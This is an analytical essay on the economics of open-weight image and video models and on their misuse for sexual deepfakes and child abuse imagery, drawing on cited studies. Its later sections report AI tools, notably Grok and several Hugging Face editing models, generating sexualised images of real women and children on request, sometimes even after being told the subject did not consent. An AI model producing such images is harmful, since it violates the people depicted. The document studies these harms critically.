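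Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model loses a company 20% of its service's revenue, brings in new customers worth 10%, and has other benefits worth $500,000. A service that would earn $1 million loses a net $100,000 in revenue, which is less than the other benefits, so the company should publish. At $20 million the net loss is $2 million, and the company should stop. An unknown start-up may gain more customers than it loses, so publishing would be worthwhile even without the other benefits. A company can therefore stop publishing because its model has become successful, even if nobody there has changed their mind about openness.

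A supplier can also try to make $f$ smaller by forbidding commercial use, publishing only a small version of the model, or leaving out a part that professionals need. Black Forest Labs and MiniMax have done versions of all three.

| Model family | Weights under the free Apache 2.0 licence | Weights under the company's own licence | Only as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | schnell | dev | pro |
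| FLUX.2 | klein 4B | dev, klein 9B | pro, flex, max |
| FLUX 3 | None | Image Klein | The full Image model |
| Wan | 2.1, 2.2 | None | 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 3.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | None | H3-Base | Input planning, 2K output |

### Flux

Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who led the work on Stable Diffusion, founded Black Forest Labs in 2024 with Andreas Blattmann and several other former employees of Stability AI. They released FLUX.1 that August in three versions. Anyone could use the fast version, schnell, for any purpose. The better version, dev, had downloadable weights but a non-commercial licence, and customers could use the best version, pro, only through an API.

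The company kept roughly this arrangement for FLUX.2. Its smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, is free for all uses, while the 9-billion version "requires commercial license", according to Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026). The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows free use only for "non-commercial and non-production" purposes. In *Open Source Image Models* (2026), invideo interprets these terms as letting people sell the pictures they make but requiring payment to run the model as part of a business.

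In September 2025, Black Forest Labs charged $999 a month for the standard commercial licence for its dev models, which covered up to 100,000 images, and a cent for each image after that (*Overview & Pricing*, 2025). A business that made 250,000 images a month would have paid $2,499 and would also have needed its own graphics cards. The company's newest small model starts at $0.009 per image through the API, so the same number of images costs $2,250 at that price. The two prices are a year apart and apply to different models, but they suggest that few businesses would run Flux themselves just to save money. They are more likely to do it to keep their pictures private or use their own adapters.

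The licence also restricts people who improve the model. When sanrenti published *Flux2 Klein 9B True V3*, a fine-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter model, it had to carry the same non-commercial terms. On the model's page, sanrenti thanks more than a dozen video makers and other community members for testing and advice, and asks users to help pay for more computing power. Black Forest Labs benefits from the improved version, and businesses can't use it without paying the company.

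FLUX 3 came out as a closed model in July 2026. When the company launched its image version in early October, gen-ai.news reported that open weights would follow within weeks. The company did release open weights in that time, but for a smaller model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion parameters and a new licence called the FLUX Kommunity License. FLUX 3 was the first generation without a model under the free Apache licence.

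This release was still generous to people who train adapters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced both a fast, step-distilled version and a slower base version meant for fine-tuning, which is close to what H3's users had begged MiniMax for. A quantised version runs on a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Ostris's AI Toolkit, an independent developer's training program, supported it from the first day.

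In Black Forest Labs' own tests, viewers rated Image Klein above FLUX.2 [pro], which the company had introduced as a paid service 11 months earlier. If outside tests confirm this, people can now download a better model than the company was selling the year before. They still can't download its best current model, and the hosted version of Klein has extra tools that the download lacks, including one that expands prompts and one that restores every pixel outside the edited area.

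Black Forest Labs seems to make most of its money by selling to other companies. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft all build on its models, according to movetheneedle.news. The stock-media company Envato has made more than 51 million images with Flux, about a quarter of the images its customers generate, according to Black Forest Labs' *How Envato Built Its Creative AI Engine on FLUX* (2026). Envato gets early access to new models and can contact the team directly, while hobbyists can post requests on a forum.

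None of these releases is open source in the strict sense. The European Open Source AI Index, in its *FLUX* entry, found no list of the data used to train FLUX.2 [dev], and Hugging Face gives people the weights only after they agree to conditions.

### Wan

Alibaba was for a time the most generous large supplier of video models. On 26 February 2025, Alibaba (2025) announced the weights of four Wan 2.1 models in two sizes, 14 billion parameters and 1.3 billion, the smaller of which mattered to people with ordinary graphics cards. Wan 2.2 followed on 28 July. Both versions came under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company could build a paid service on them without asking Alibaba. However, in its *Wan* entry, the European Open Source AI Index reported finding no explicit description of the training data.

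Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its Wan models after version 2.2. Atlas Cloud (2026) searched Alibaba's official Wan pages on 20 August 2026 and found 27 repositories on Hugging Face and six on GitHub, none with a version number above 2.2. Versions 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 had appeared only as services. Atlas Cloud sells access to hosted models, so it profits when people can't run a model themselves, but anyone can repeat its search.

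Wan 2.1 and 2.2 had more than 30 million downloads between them, and over 100 developers soon voted for a GitHub request for the weights of 2.5, according to the newsletter AI Central. Alibaba had also said publicly that it would keep publishing new versions of Wan, but neither the request nor this promise had led to the release of any weights by August 2026.

The formula above offers one explanation, since a video model good enough for advertisers is worth more as a paid service. Alibaba may equally have worried about copyright or about competitors copying its work. By September 2026, its Qwen-Image-2.1 was the highest-rated image model with published weights, so AI Central overstated the change when it described a "coordinated pivot" that included Alibaba's image models. The company seems to decide model by model whether to publish weights, which makes it hard for outsiders to plan around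 its releases.

### MiniMax H3

When MiniMax published H3 in August 2026, it filled the gap Alibaba had left. But H3 has three stages, and the published weights cover only the middle one, H3-Base. The first stage turns the user's prompt and reference files into a detailed plan for the clip. H3-Base then generates the clip with a shorter side of 768 pixels. The last stage feeds that clip and the original plan back into H3 to produce a sharper 2K version, which can recover small text that ordinary enlargement could only approximate.

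People with the weights can still get 2K output. They send their prompt and references to MiniMax's API, generate the clip on their own machine from the plan that comes back, and upload the clip for the final stage. They control the stage that takes adapters but pay for the other two. They also lose some privacy, because MiniMax's automatic filters check the text, images and videos they submit.

In its model card, MiniMax gives technical reasons for opening the base but not the planning and 2K stages. It says that planning relies on several hosted models and services, and that the 2K stage was too complex to release at once but will be published when it is ready. Huachuang Securities saw a commercial reason instead: opening the base could spread MiniMax's influence, while keeping the valuable planning and high-definition stages could still give customers a reason to pay. Both explanations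 could be true, but releasing the 2K stage would support MiniMax's.

The hosted service was already cheap, at 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per second of 2K video, or 12 yuan for a full 15-second clip. 王慧莹 put this at less than a third of the usual industry price. MiniMax is a listed company, and 王慧莹 doubts whether investors will wait for an open strategy to make money.

The licence caused more anger than the missing stages. Shinku pointed out in *People in the United States of America can't use this model* that it excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. MiniMax, in its *Q&A About License*, blamed unsettled rules on AI video and, for the United States, a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. It offered the API everywhere because it can filter what its own servers produce but can't control a downloaded model.

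This is a reasonable distinction, but MiniMax enforced it oddly. People in the excluded places could apply for a licence, and the company said it would review each applicant's safeguards. Someone who appeared to speak for MiniMax then told a user in the same thread that applicants would get access automatically. If so, the review can't have been thorough. The form also had a field for the full legal name of the applicant's company, and one user wondered what a hobbyist should write there.

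Another user complained that MiniMax had promoted H3 as an open release while barring "a substantial part of that very community". A third saw no way for MiniMax to stop individuals from downloading the files, and expected only companies to obey the licence. That is probably right. Hobbyists in London or Chicago can keep experimenting at some legal risk, but a studio there can't safely build a business on what they discover.

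### Retraining a model without a large company

Some people outside the large firms have tried to escape this dependence by making their own base models. The best-known attempts, Pony, Chroma and Anima, all started from weights a company had published.

A developer known as AstraliteHeart made Pony Diffusion V6 XL by retraining SDXL on about 2.6 million pictures, many of cartoon and anime characters. The result differed so much from SDXL that users treated it as a separate base model and made thousands of adapters for it. AstraliteHeart had labelled the training pictures with scores so that users could ask for high-quality images, but a mistake in the labelling meant that the model responded properly only to a long string of score tags. By the time the mistake came to light, another training run would have been too expensive for the project's small budget, so users pasted the string into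 every prompt.

For Pony V7, AstraliteHeart switched to AuraFlow, an open-weight model from the hosting company fal, largely because its licence was freer than those of Stability AI's newer models. Simo Ryu, who had brought LoRA to Stable Diffusion as a personal project, was one of AuraFlow's main developers. Pony V7 came out in late 2025 after more than a year of work and disappointed many users. A company can train another model after one fails, but a small team may have spent its whole budget on the first.

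The developer Lodestone Rock built Chroma from FLUX.1 [schnell], the only FLUX.1 model with a free licence. Schnell had been distilled to work in a few steps, which made it hard to fine-tune, so the training had to undo the distillation as well as teach new material. Lodestone Rock also cut the model from about 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion, mostly by shrinking the modulation layers, the same part that H3's users later replaced with a table. The project depended on an anonymous donor, who paid for the main training run. Chroma was released in 2025 under the Apache licence, which is freer than the licences of most company models.

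Anima is a 2-billion-parameter model for anime and other illustration. CircleStone Labs made it with Comfy Org in 2026, starting from an Nvidia model, and released it under a non-commercial licence with terms much like those of Flux. So even a project with roots in the hobbyist community worked with one company and built on another's model.

Total budgets for these projects are harder to establish than their sources of money. NovelAI's retraining of SDXL took around $150,000 of computing, which is probably a fair guide to what an ambitious project can cost. A wealthy donor or a small business can afford that sum, which pays for a model that is much better at one kind of picture, but not for a new architecture or a new type of input such as sound. A university can train a good image model from scratch, as Princeton did with i1, but Princeton could do so only because Google supplied most of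 the computing.

Several organisations have tried to pool their efforts through the Open Model Initiative, a Linux Foundation project for freely licensed models, which Comfy Org joined in August 2024. The initiative doesn't seem to have produced a base model that many people use. Baldwin and von Hippel's analysis roughly predicts this, since a training run is hard to divide among contributors.

These developers can choose which company's model to build on, and the licence matters to them. AstraliteHeart and Lodestone Rock each chose a model partly because its terms allowed them to publish freely. A supplier that wants independent developers to improve its model can attract them with an Apache licence, which requires no extra computing. Black Forest Labs used one for schnell but not for FLUX 3.

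### Comfy Org sells computers and other companies' models

ComfyUI is free software under the GPLv3 licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Its creator left Stability AI to start Comfy Org, a venture-funded company that needs to earn money from something other than the program.

Part of that income comes from Comfy Cloud. Sun (2026), in *Your custom ComfyUI is now in Comfy Cloud*, announced on 18 November that customers on any paid plan could run their own collection of nodes, models and adapters on rented graphics cards. Rates range from $1.75 to $11.23 an hour, charged by the second while the card is working. Customers can run two jobs at once on a cheaper plan and 20 on a team plan. An artist who joins a project can open the same setup as her colleagues in a browser.

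Comfy Cloud suits professionals, because a morning spent repairing a broken installation may cost them more than renting a good graphics card for a day. It also removes one practical advantage of closed services, which is that someone else keeps them running. But customers can include private nodes, so studios can conveniently use the community's tools without adding to them.

Comfy Org also sells access to closed models, which users pay for with credits when they run ComfyUI's partner nodes. The company can therefore earn money whether its customers choose open or closed models. If suppliers stop publishing weights, more and more nodes will send requests to somebody else's server. Users could still change the order of the operations and what happens between them, but not the guidance calculation inside a closed model.

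Comfy Org still has good reasons to support open models. Its cloud service needs models it can run on its own graphics cards, and users have less need for a complicated editor if every box in it just calls an API. These reasons may explain its partnership on Anima and its work to support H3 on the day of its release. Customers who dislike Comfy Org's prices can also leave more easily than Midjourney's can, because the program is free and their workflows will run on any other machine that has the right files.

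Simo Ryu and ComfyUI's creator both moved from hobby projects to companies. Rombach and Esser began in academic research and now run a company valued at $3.25 billion. These moves bring practical knowledge into companies and give hobbyists an incentive to publish impressive work, but a skilled volunteer may stop maintaining a popular tool after finding a job.

### When a supplier leaves

OpenAI closed Sora, its famous video generator, in 2026. 王慧莹's article dates the closure to the first half of the year and attributes it to commercial difficulties. The same article cites a report that ByteDance's Seedance business was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year, so a lack of paying customers for AI video can't explain the closure.

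A film-maker halfway through a series made with Sora could keep the clips she had downloaded, but she could no longer produce a matching shot, extend a scene or correct a character's coat. Her knowledge of how to prompt Sora was of little use unless another model responded in the same way. However many customers wanted the service, nobody outside OpenAI could keep it running, because they didn't have the weights.

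After Alibaba stopped publishing Wan's weights, a film-maker who used Wan 2.2 still had a working model, adapters and workflows. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms, so she could finish the series and sell it. But her tools would gradually fall behind. Wan 2.2 makes silent clips, and even extensive fine-tuning was unlikely to turn it into a model like Wan 3.0. As other people moved to newer models, fewer of them would write ComfyUI nodes for hers or fix it when a ComfyUI update broke something.

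She could also switch to H3 when it appeared, but her Wan adapters wouldn't work with it. A published model protects finished and current work very well but gives almost no protection to future work.

A business that uses FLUX.2 [dev] is between these two cases. It has the file, so the model won't disappear, but it pays monthly for the right to use the model commercially. If Black Forest Labs raised the price or withdrew the licence, the business might have to stop using a model that still ran on its own computers. The licence terms therefore matter to professionals nearly as much as having the weights.

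Companies that train base models make the field's most expensive choices. MiniMax decided that H3 would accept sound and up to twelve reference files, and Black Forest Labs decided how large a model its users would get. Users can make those models smaller, faster and better at particular subjects, and they mostly choose which of these changes to work on, because neither company has to approve an adapter. Comfy Org has a growing influence over the tools through its choices of which models to support first and which nodes to accept into its cloud.

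Users' main power over suppliers is to choose between them. This worked well in August 2026, when people who had been stuck on Wan 2.2 for a year could move to MiniMax's H3. But it works only if some company still finds it worthwhile to publish a good model. No other open-weight family came close to H3 for video with sound, so if MiniMax stopped publishing its models, users would keep the version they had but have no comparable successor.

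## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery from open and closed tools

A developer can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded. This lets a film-maker finish a series with the same model, but it also lets someone keep using the model to make sexual pictures of a classmate. Such pictures are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Offenders also use image and video generators to make child sexual abuse imagery, some of it depicting real children.

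Critics of open-weight models often cite their use to make sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery, and defenders reply that people were making such images with Photoshop long before. Closed services have also had scandals, the largest involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

### How much harm does an open model add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the debate should be about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of older technology or closed models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people use an open model to make a sexual picture of someone they know, and that 30 of them would otherwise have made much the same picture with another tool. The marginal harm comes from the pictures made by the other 70, plus any harm added because the open model let those 30 make more pictures or more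 realistic ones.

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst should take six steps:

1. Describe the misuse and who would do it.
2. Establish how much of it happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They then applied the test to two cases, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and "considerable" for altered intimate images.

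Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that such images were not new. Photoshop users had made them for years, and by 2020 people had used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let people fine-tune a generator on a particular person, and others could then use the result with little skill. Developers of closed models can enforce restrictions that users of open models can easily remove. Open models cannot realistically be recalled because they run on ordinary laptops. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more feasible to act against the distribution of models made specifically for abuse.

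An open model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer, because its safeguards may be poor. The comparison also changes over time, because copies of Stable Diffusion will stay in circulation whatever companies publish next. A new open-weight model therefore adds only the harm that older ones couldn't do as well, so open models as a group can have a high marginal risk while one more release has a low one. Even a high marginal risk wouldn't settle whether a company should publish its weights, because it doesn't account for the benefits.

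### Thirty-four thousand models of real people

Deepfakes are realistic fake images of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the most thorough count of models for making them. It covers every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", and reports 34,439 models with 14,908,183 downloads between the site's launch in November 2022 and about the end of 2024. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA adapters.

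The average model had about 430 downloads, but the 100 most popular averaged more than 14,000. Of those 100, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two groups. Nearly half the subjects worked in film or television, and most of the others were musicians, performers in adult films or internet personalities. Not all of them were celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 models had tags that referred to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

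A small group did much of the uploading. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders. About half had shared a single model, while one had shared 975.

It is harder to tell how many of these models were meant for sexual pictures, because for ethical reasons the researchers generated no pictures and could judge purpose only from names, tags and descriptions. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but fewer than 0.5% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages, so creators had a reason to hide a model's purpose. But "sexy" may only mean that the creator finds an actress attractive.

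They also labelled by hand 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Only 197 were on Hugging Face.

Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, and by December about 44% of the Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that Flux made deepfake models much more accessible. If so, releasing a new base model carried marginal risk, because it added to the harm even though Stable Diffusion was already widely available. But some of the new uploads probably replaced Stable Diffusion adapters, which don't work with Flux, and the published counts don't separate newly depicted people from those who already had adapters.

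Such files can stay in circulation after one site removes them. After payment companies pressed Civitai into banning AI models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face told the newsletter Transformer in 2025 that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and asked people to report any they found (Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

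### Image editors that run in a browser

An adapter is useful only to someone who can run a model, but Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web apps that let visitors use a model without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied these apps in *Unmoderated by Design* for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies.

Researchers started with up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They used a language model to search the code of those that produced pictures or video for checks on explicit content. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the finished result, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

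A missing check would matter less if the underlying models refused such requests or couldn't fulfil them, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They used an AI-generated picture of a woman so that no real person was involved. Seven of the models undressed her in response to a plain request. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, but Bouchaud and Semenzin tested only models on Hugging Face.

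To find out what visitors wanted, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand.

About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was a woman in 95% of cases. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Recognisable people featured in only 3.6% of requests.

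Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual, but that seems too confident. They recorded no account names or addresses, which was right for privacy but means one person who reworded a request five times could count as five requests. The error message gave people a reason to do that. Someone who wants to remove a background can also use almost any closed service, while people whose requests those services refuse have to go elsewhere. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what people want from image editors in general. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Even so, they received hundreds of requests to undress or sexualise someone in one week, with tools that nobody had promoted.

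AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and incorporated some of the company's feedback, but the study doesn't describe that feedback. Two days after publication, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, sent Hugging Face a letter asking what review it had applied to image-editing Spaces before they went public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). In a 5 August update to the project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that could automatically find Spaces capable of making such images.

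Hugging Face Spaces have features of both open and closed tools. The models are open, so a programmer can offer one to the public without asking the company that trained it. But visitors use a Space much as they would a closed service, with the model running on someone else's server. Public weights don't prevent the programmer or Hugging Face from checking each picture before the visitor sees it, so the lack of a check is their decision.

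### Child abuse imagery and the tools behind it

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to examine child sexual abuse imagery so that they can get it removed. In 2025, they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, according to the charity's *Harm without limits* (2026). They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of the videos were in Category A, the most extreme class, compared with 43% of criminal videos not made with AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which the analysts recorded a sex.

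These counts include only what the analysts found, so better searching or more reports from the public could raise them. These changes are unlikely to explain a 265-fold rise in videos, particularly in a year when much better video models became available to download. AI-generated material was still a small part of the abuse imagery the foundation handled. Its analysts can't see what people keep on their own machines or exchange through encrypted services, and the foundation expects the true scale to be considerably larger.

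Some of this material depicts children who have already suffered abuse. The foundation calls one of them Olivia. A man she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and his pictures of her spread widely online. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained adapters to produce new images of her as a child. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models on a dark web forum, which people reach through anonymising software, some of them made to depict known victims.

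The foundation describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice". These models run offline, so nobody moderates or records what the user does. Members of some dark web forums advise each other not to use services that run on a company's servers, naming Grok's image generator as an example, because the company could keep records that identify them. Some forums ban people who try to use these services.

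This is the best evidence that openness itself adds to the harm, since these offenders choose open models for the privacy that closed services can't give them. It comes from organised and cautious groups, however, and other offenders are less careful. The foundation also found that people had used Grok's own app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, as Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported. (How abuse images got into some models' training data is a separate problem.)

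### Eleven days of Grok

Grok has a public account on the social network X, which belongs to the same company. In late 2025, users could reply to someone else's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original. Many people began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

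Those three *New York Times* reporters made one of the two main estimates of how many of the images were sexual. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to identify which of those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

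The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that Musk unsuccessfully sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised. The center therefore estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

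It used the same method for children. If $k$ images out of a sample of $n$ are of a certain kind, the estimate for all $N$ images is

$$\hat{N}_k = N\,\frac{k}{n}$$

The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives 4.6 million × 101 / 20,000, or about 23,000. With so few examples, chance matters. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\,N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p = \frac{k}{n}$$

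or about 4,500, so the range runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It would be wider if the software or the reviewers misjudged ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and some sexualised pictures may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

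The margin of error on the 3 million total is only about 30,000, so chance can't explain the gap between the two estimates. The center counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear.

Neither figure is a count of non-consensual images. The center cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photos or the requests, or established whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people will have altered pictures of themselves, but probably not many. In an earlier AI Forensics study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok were to another person's post. That figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

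Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. About 53% showed someone in minimal clothing, and four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed a public figure that the software recognised.

Grok's output far exceeded what earlier deepfake sites hosted. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

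### What xAI changed, and what later checks found

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to people who paid for some premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it stopped all users, including paying ones, from using the account to put real people in revealing clothes. It also said that Grok would block such images wherever they were illegal (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*).

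These measures had a large effect on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of pictures with someone in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% in samples from 13 and 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the second restriction to 14 January, so it can't have caused all of this fall.

But Grok's separate app and website still made far more explicit pictures than its account on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images there of people who appeared to be minors.

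In mid and late January, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with dozens of requests for sexualized images. It often complied in private, even when told that the person in the photo did not consent (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). In spring, NBC News found dozens of such images that people had posted on X within a month (NewsX, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Under Fire*). In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women and an American politician on Grok's website (Clubic, 2026, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*). xAI removed the ones WIRED had found (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

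The later checks showed that the problem continued but did not measure how much of it remained. Dozens of examples could come from a service that lets through one bad request in ten thousand or from one that lets through one in ten. Regulators with legal powers to demand records may eventually find out more. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, was still investigating X in October and had made no finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

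### Downloads, requests and finished pictures

Each of the main studies counted something different.

| Study | What it counted | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Downloads of celebrity models from Civitai | 14.9 million in about two years | How many sexual pictures people made |
| Bouchaud and Semenzin | Requests to the researchers' own Spaces | 1,081 in a week | How many people sent them, and how many subjects were real |
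| Internet Watch Foundation | AI-generated abuse images and videos that analysts assessed | 8,029 in 2025 | What people made or shared in private |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women that Grok posted on X | 1.8 million in nine days | Consent, and what Grok made in private |

It is tempting to set Civitai's 14.9 million downloads against Grok's millions of images, but a download isn't a picture. If a fraction $p$ of $D$ downloads leads to sexual images, and each of those yields $m$ images on average, the total is

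$$D \times p \times m$$

If one download in a hundred leads to ten sexual pictures, the total is about 1.5 million. If one in five leads to 50 pictures, it is about 149 million. Both cases are invented, and nobody can say which is nearer the truth, because the pictures are on people's own computers and nobody keeps a central record. The celebrity models would match the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 3 million if they had produced one sexual picture for every five downloads, but their total would cover two years and the Center's covers 11 days.

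Because Grok is a closed service, xAI could in principle count every request, refusal and finished picture, including those in its app. It hasn't published such figures, so outsiders have had to work from what Grok posted in public. Even that access isn't assured. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images.

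Grok was also unusually easy to study because it replied in public. If another closed service made such pictures only in private chats, outsiders couldn't count them and could find out only by testing requests themselves. The available figures therefore can't show whether open or closed tools produce more abuse overall.

### Privacy, refusal and convenience

Comparing closed tools with one another gives better evidence. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all closed, yet the first two refused a kind of request that Grok was accepting in huge numbers. A company that keeps its weights secret can block such requests, but it may choose not to. xAI restricted the Grok account on X well before it put similar controls on its own app.

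A company's power to restrict a tool it hosts is still valuable. X cut the share of revealing pictures from about half to under a tenth in roughly two weeks. Stability AI could not do anything comparable to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's laptops, which is much of their attraction for offenders on the dark web forums that the Internet Watch Foundation studied.

Convenience seems to matter at least as much to less determined people. By January 2026, Stable Diffusion had been free to download for more than three years, and apps for undressing people in photos had existed since about 2019. Yet Grok's output of images rose 14-fold in nine days, and at least two-fifths of them were probably sexualised pictures of women, which suggests that not everyone who wanted such pictures had already been making them. Restricting image generation to paying customers then reduced the numbers sharply,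 although anyone could still have used an open model for free. Having to pay may also have deterred people by making them easier to identify.

Grok had lax rules, was free to use, and gave users an instant audience, so researchers can't tell from its case how much each factor contributed. They would need a service that changed one factor at a time.

Easier tools also seem to widen the range of victims. An adapter attracts more users if its subject is famous, whereas an editing model needs no adapter and can work from a single photo of anybody. Recognisable people made up only a small share of the subjects on both Grok and the AI Forensics Spaces. Hawkins and colleagues specifically searched for celebrities, so their sample can't be compared directly with the other two, but a shift towards victims who aren't famous is plausible.

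The people who make the images may be changing too. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that in 2024 sexual deepfakes spread through Telegram groups linked to more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and military units, and that over 80% of the people police eventually arrested were teenagers. Most of them probably didn't care whether a tool's weights were public.

The open community's clearest strength is packaging methods into tools that are easy to use. When a method alters photos of people, that packaging also lowers the skill an abuser needs, which complicates the case for the community's speed. A new open tool can therefore add to the harm even if a skilled user of Stable Diffusion could have made the same pictures in 2022.

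## Safety problems found by outside researchers

Outside researchers found links to pictures of real child abuse in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, which they could examine because it was public. People can use an image model to make abuse imagery even if its training data contained no such pictures. Outsiders found other problems because they had a model's weights or could read the code of a ComfyUI extension.

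### The LAION-5B audit

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a short text description. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began examining it in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher, who had noticed worrying keywords in the descriptions.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods to find abuse images in training data. Two of them compare a picture's hash, a short code calculated from the picture, with the hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also match a resized copy. To find images that weren't yet in any database, Thiel searched for pictures similar to the known ones and used software trained to recognise such material. The researchers did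 not view the abuse images themselves. They reported matches to the authorities, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The search covered more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset. It found 3,226 suspected instances of abuse imagery, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the researchers considered the validated number "a significant undercount". They were more cautious about the effect on image models, which can combine sexual content and children without training on images that contain both.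 They thought the abuse images probably still had some influence, and worried that repeated copies would reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

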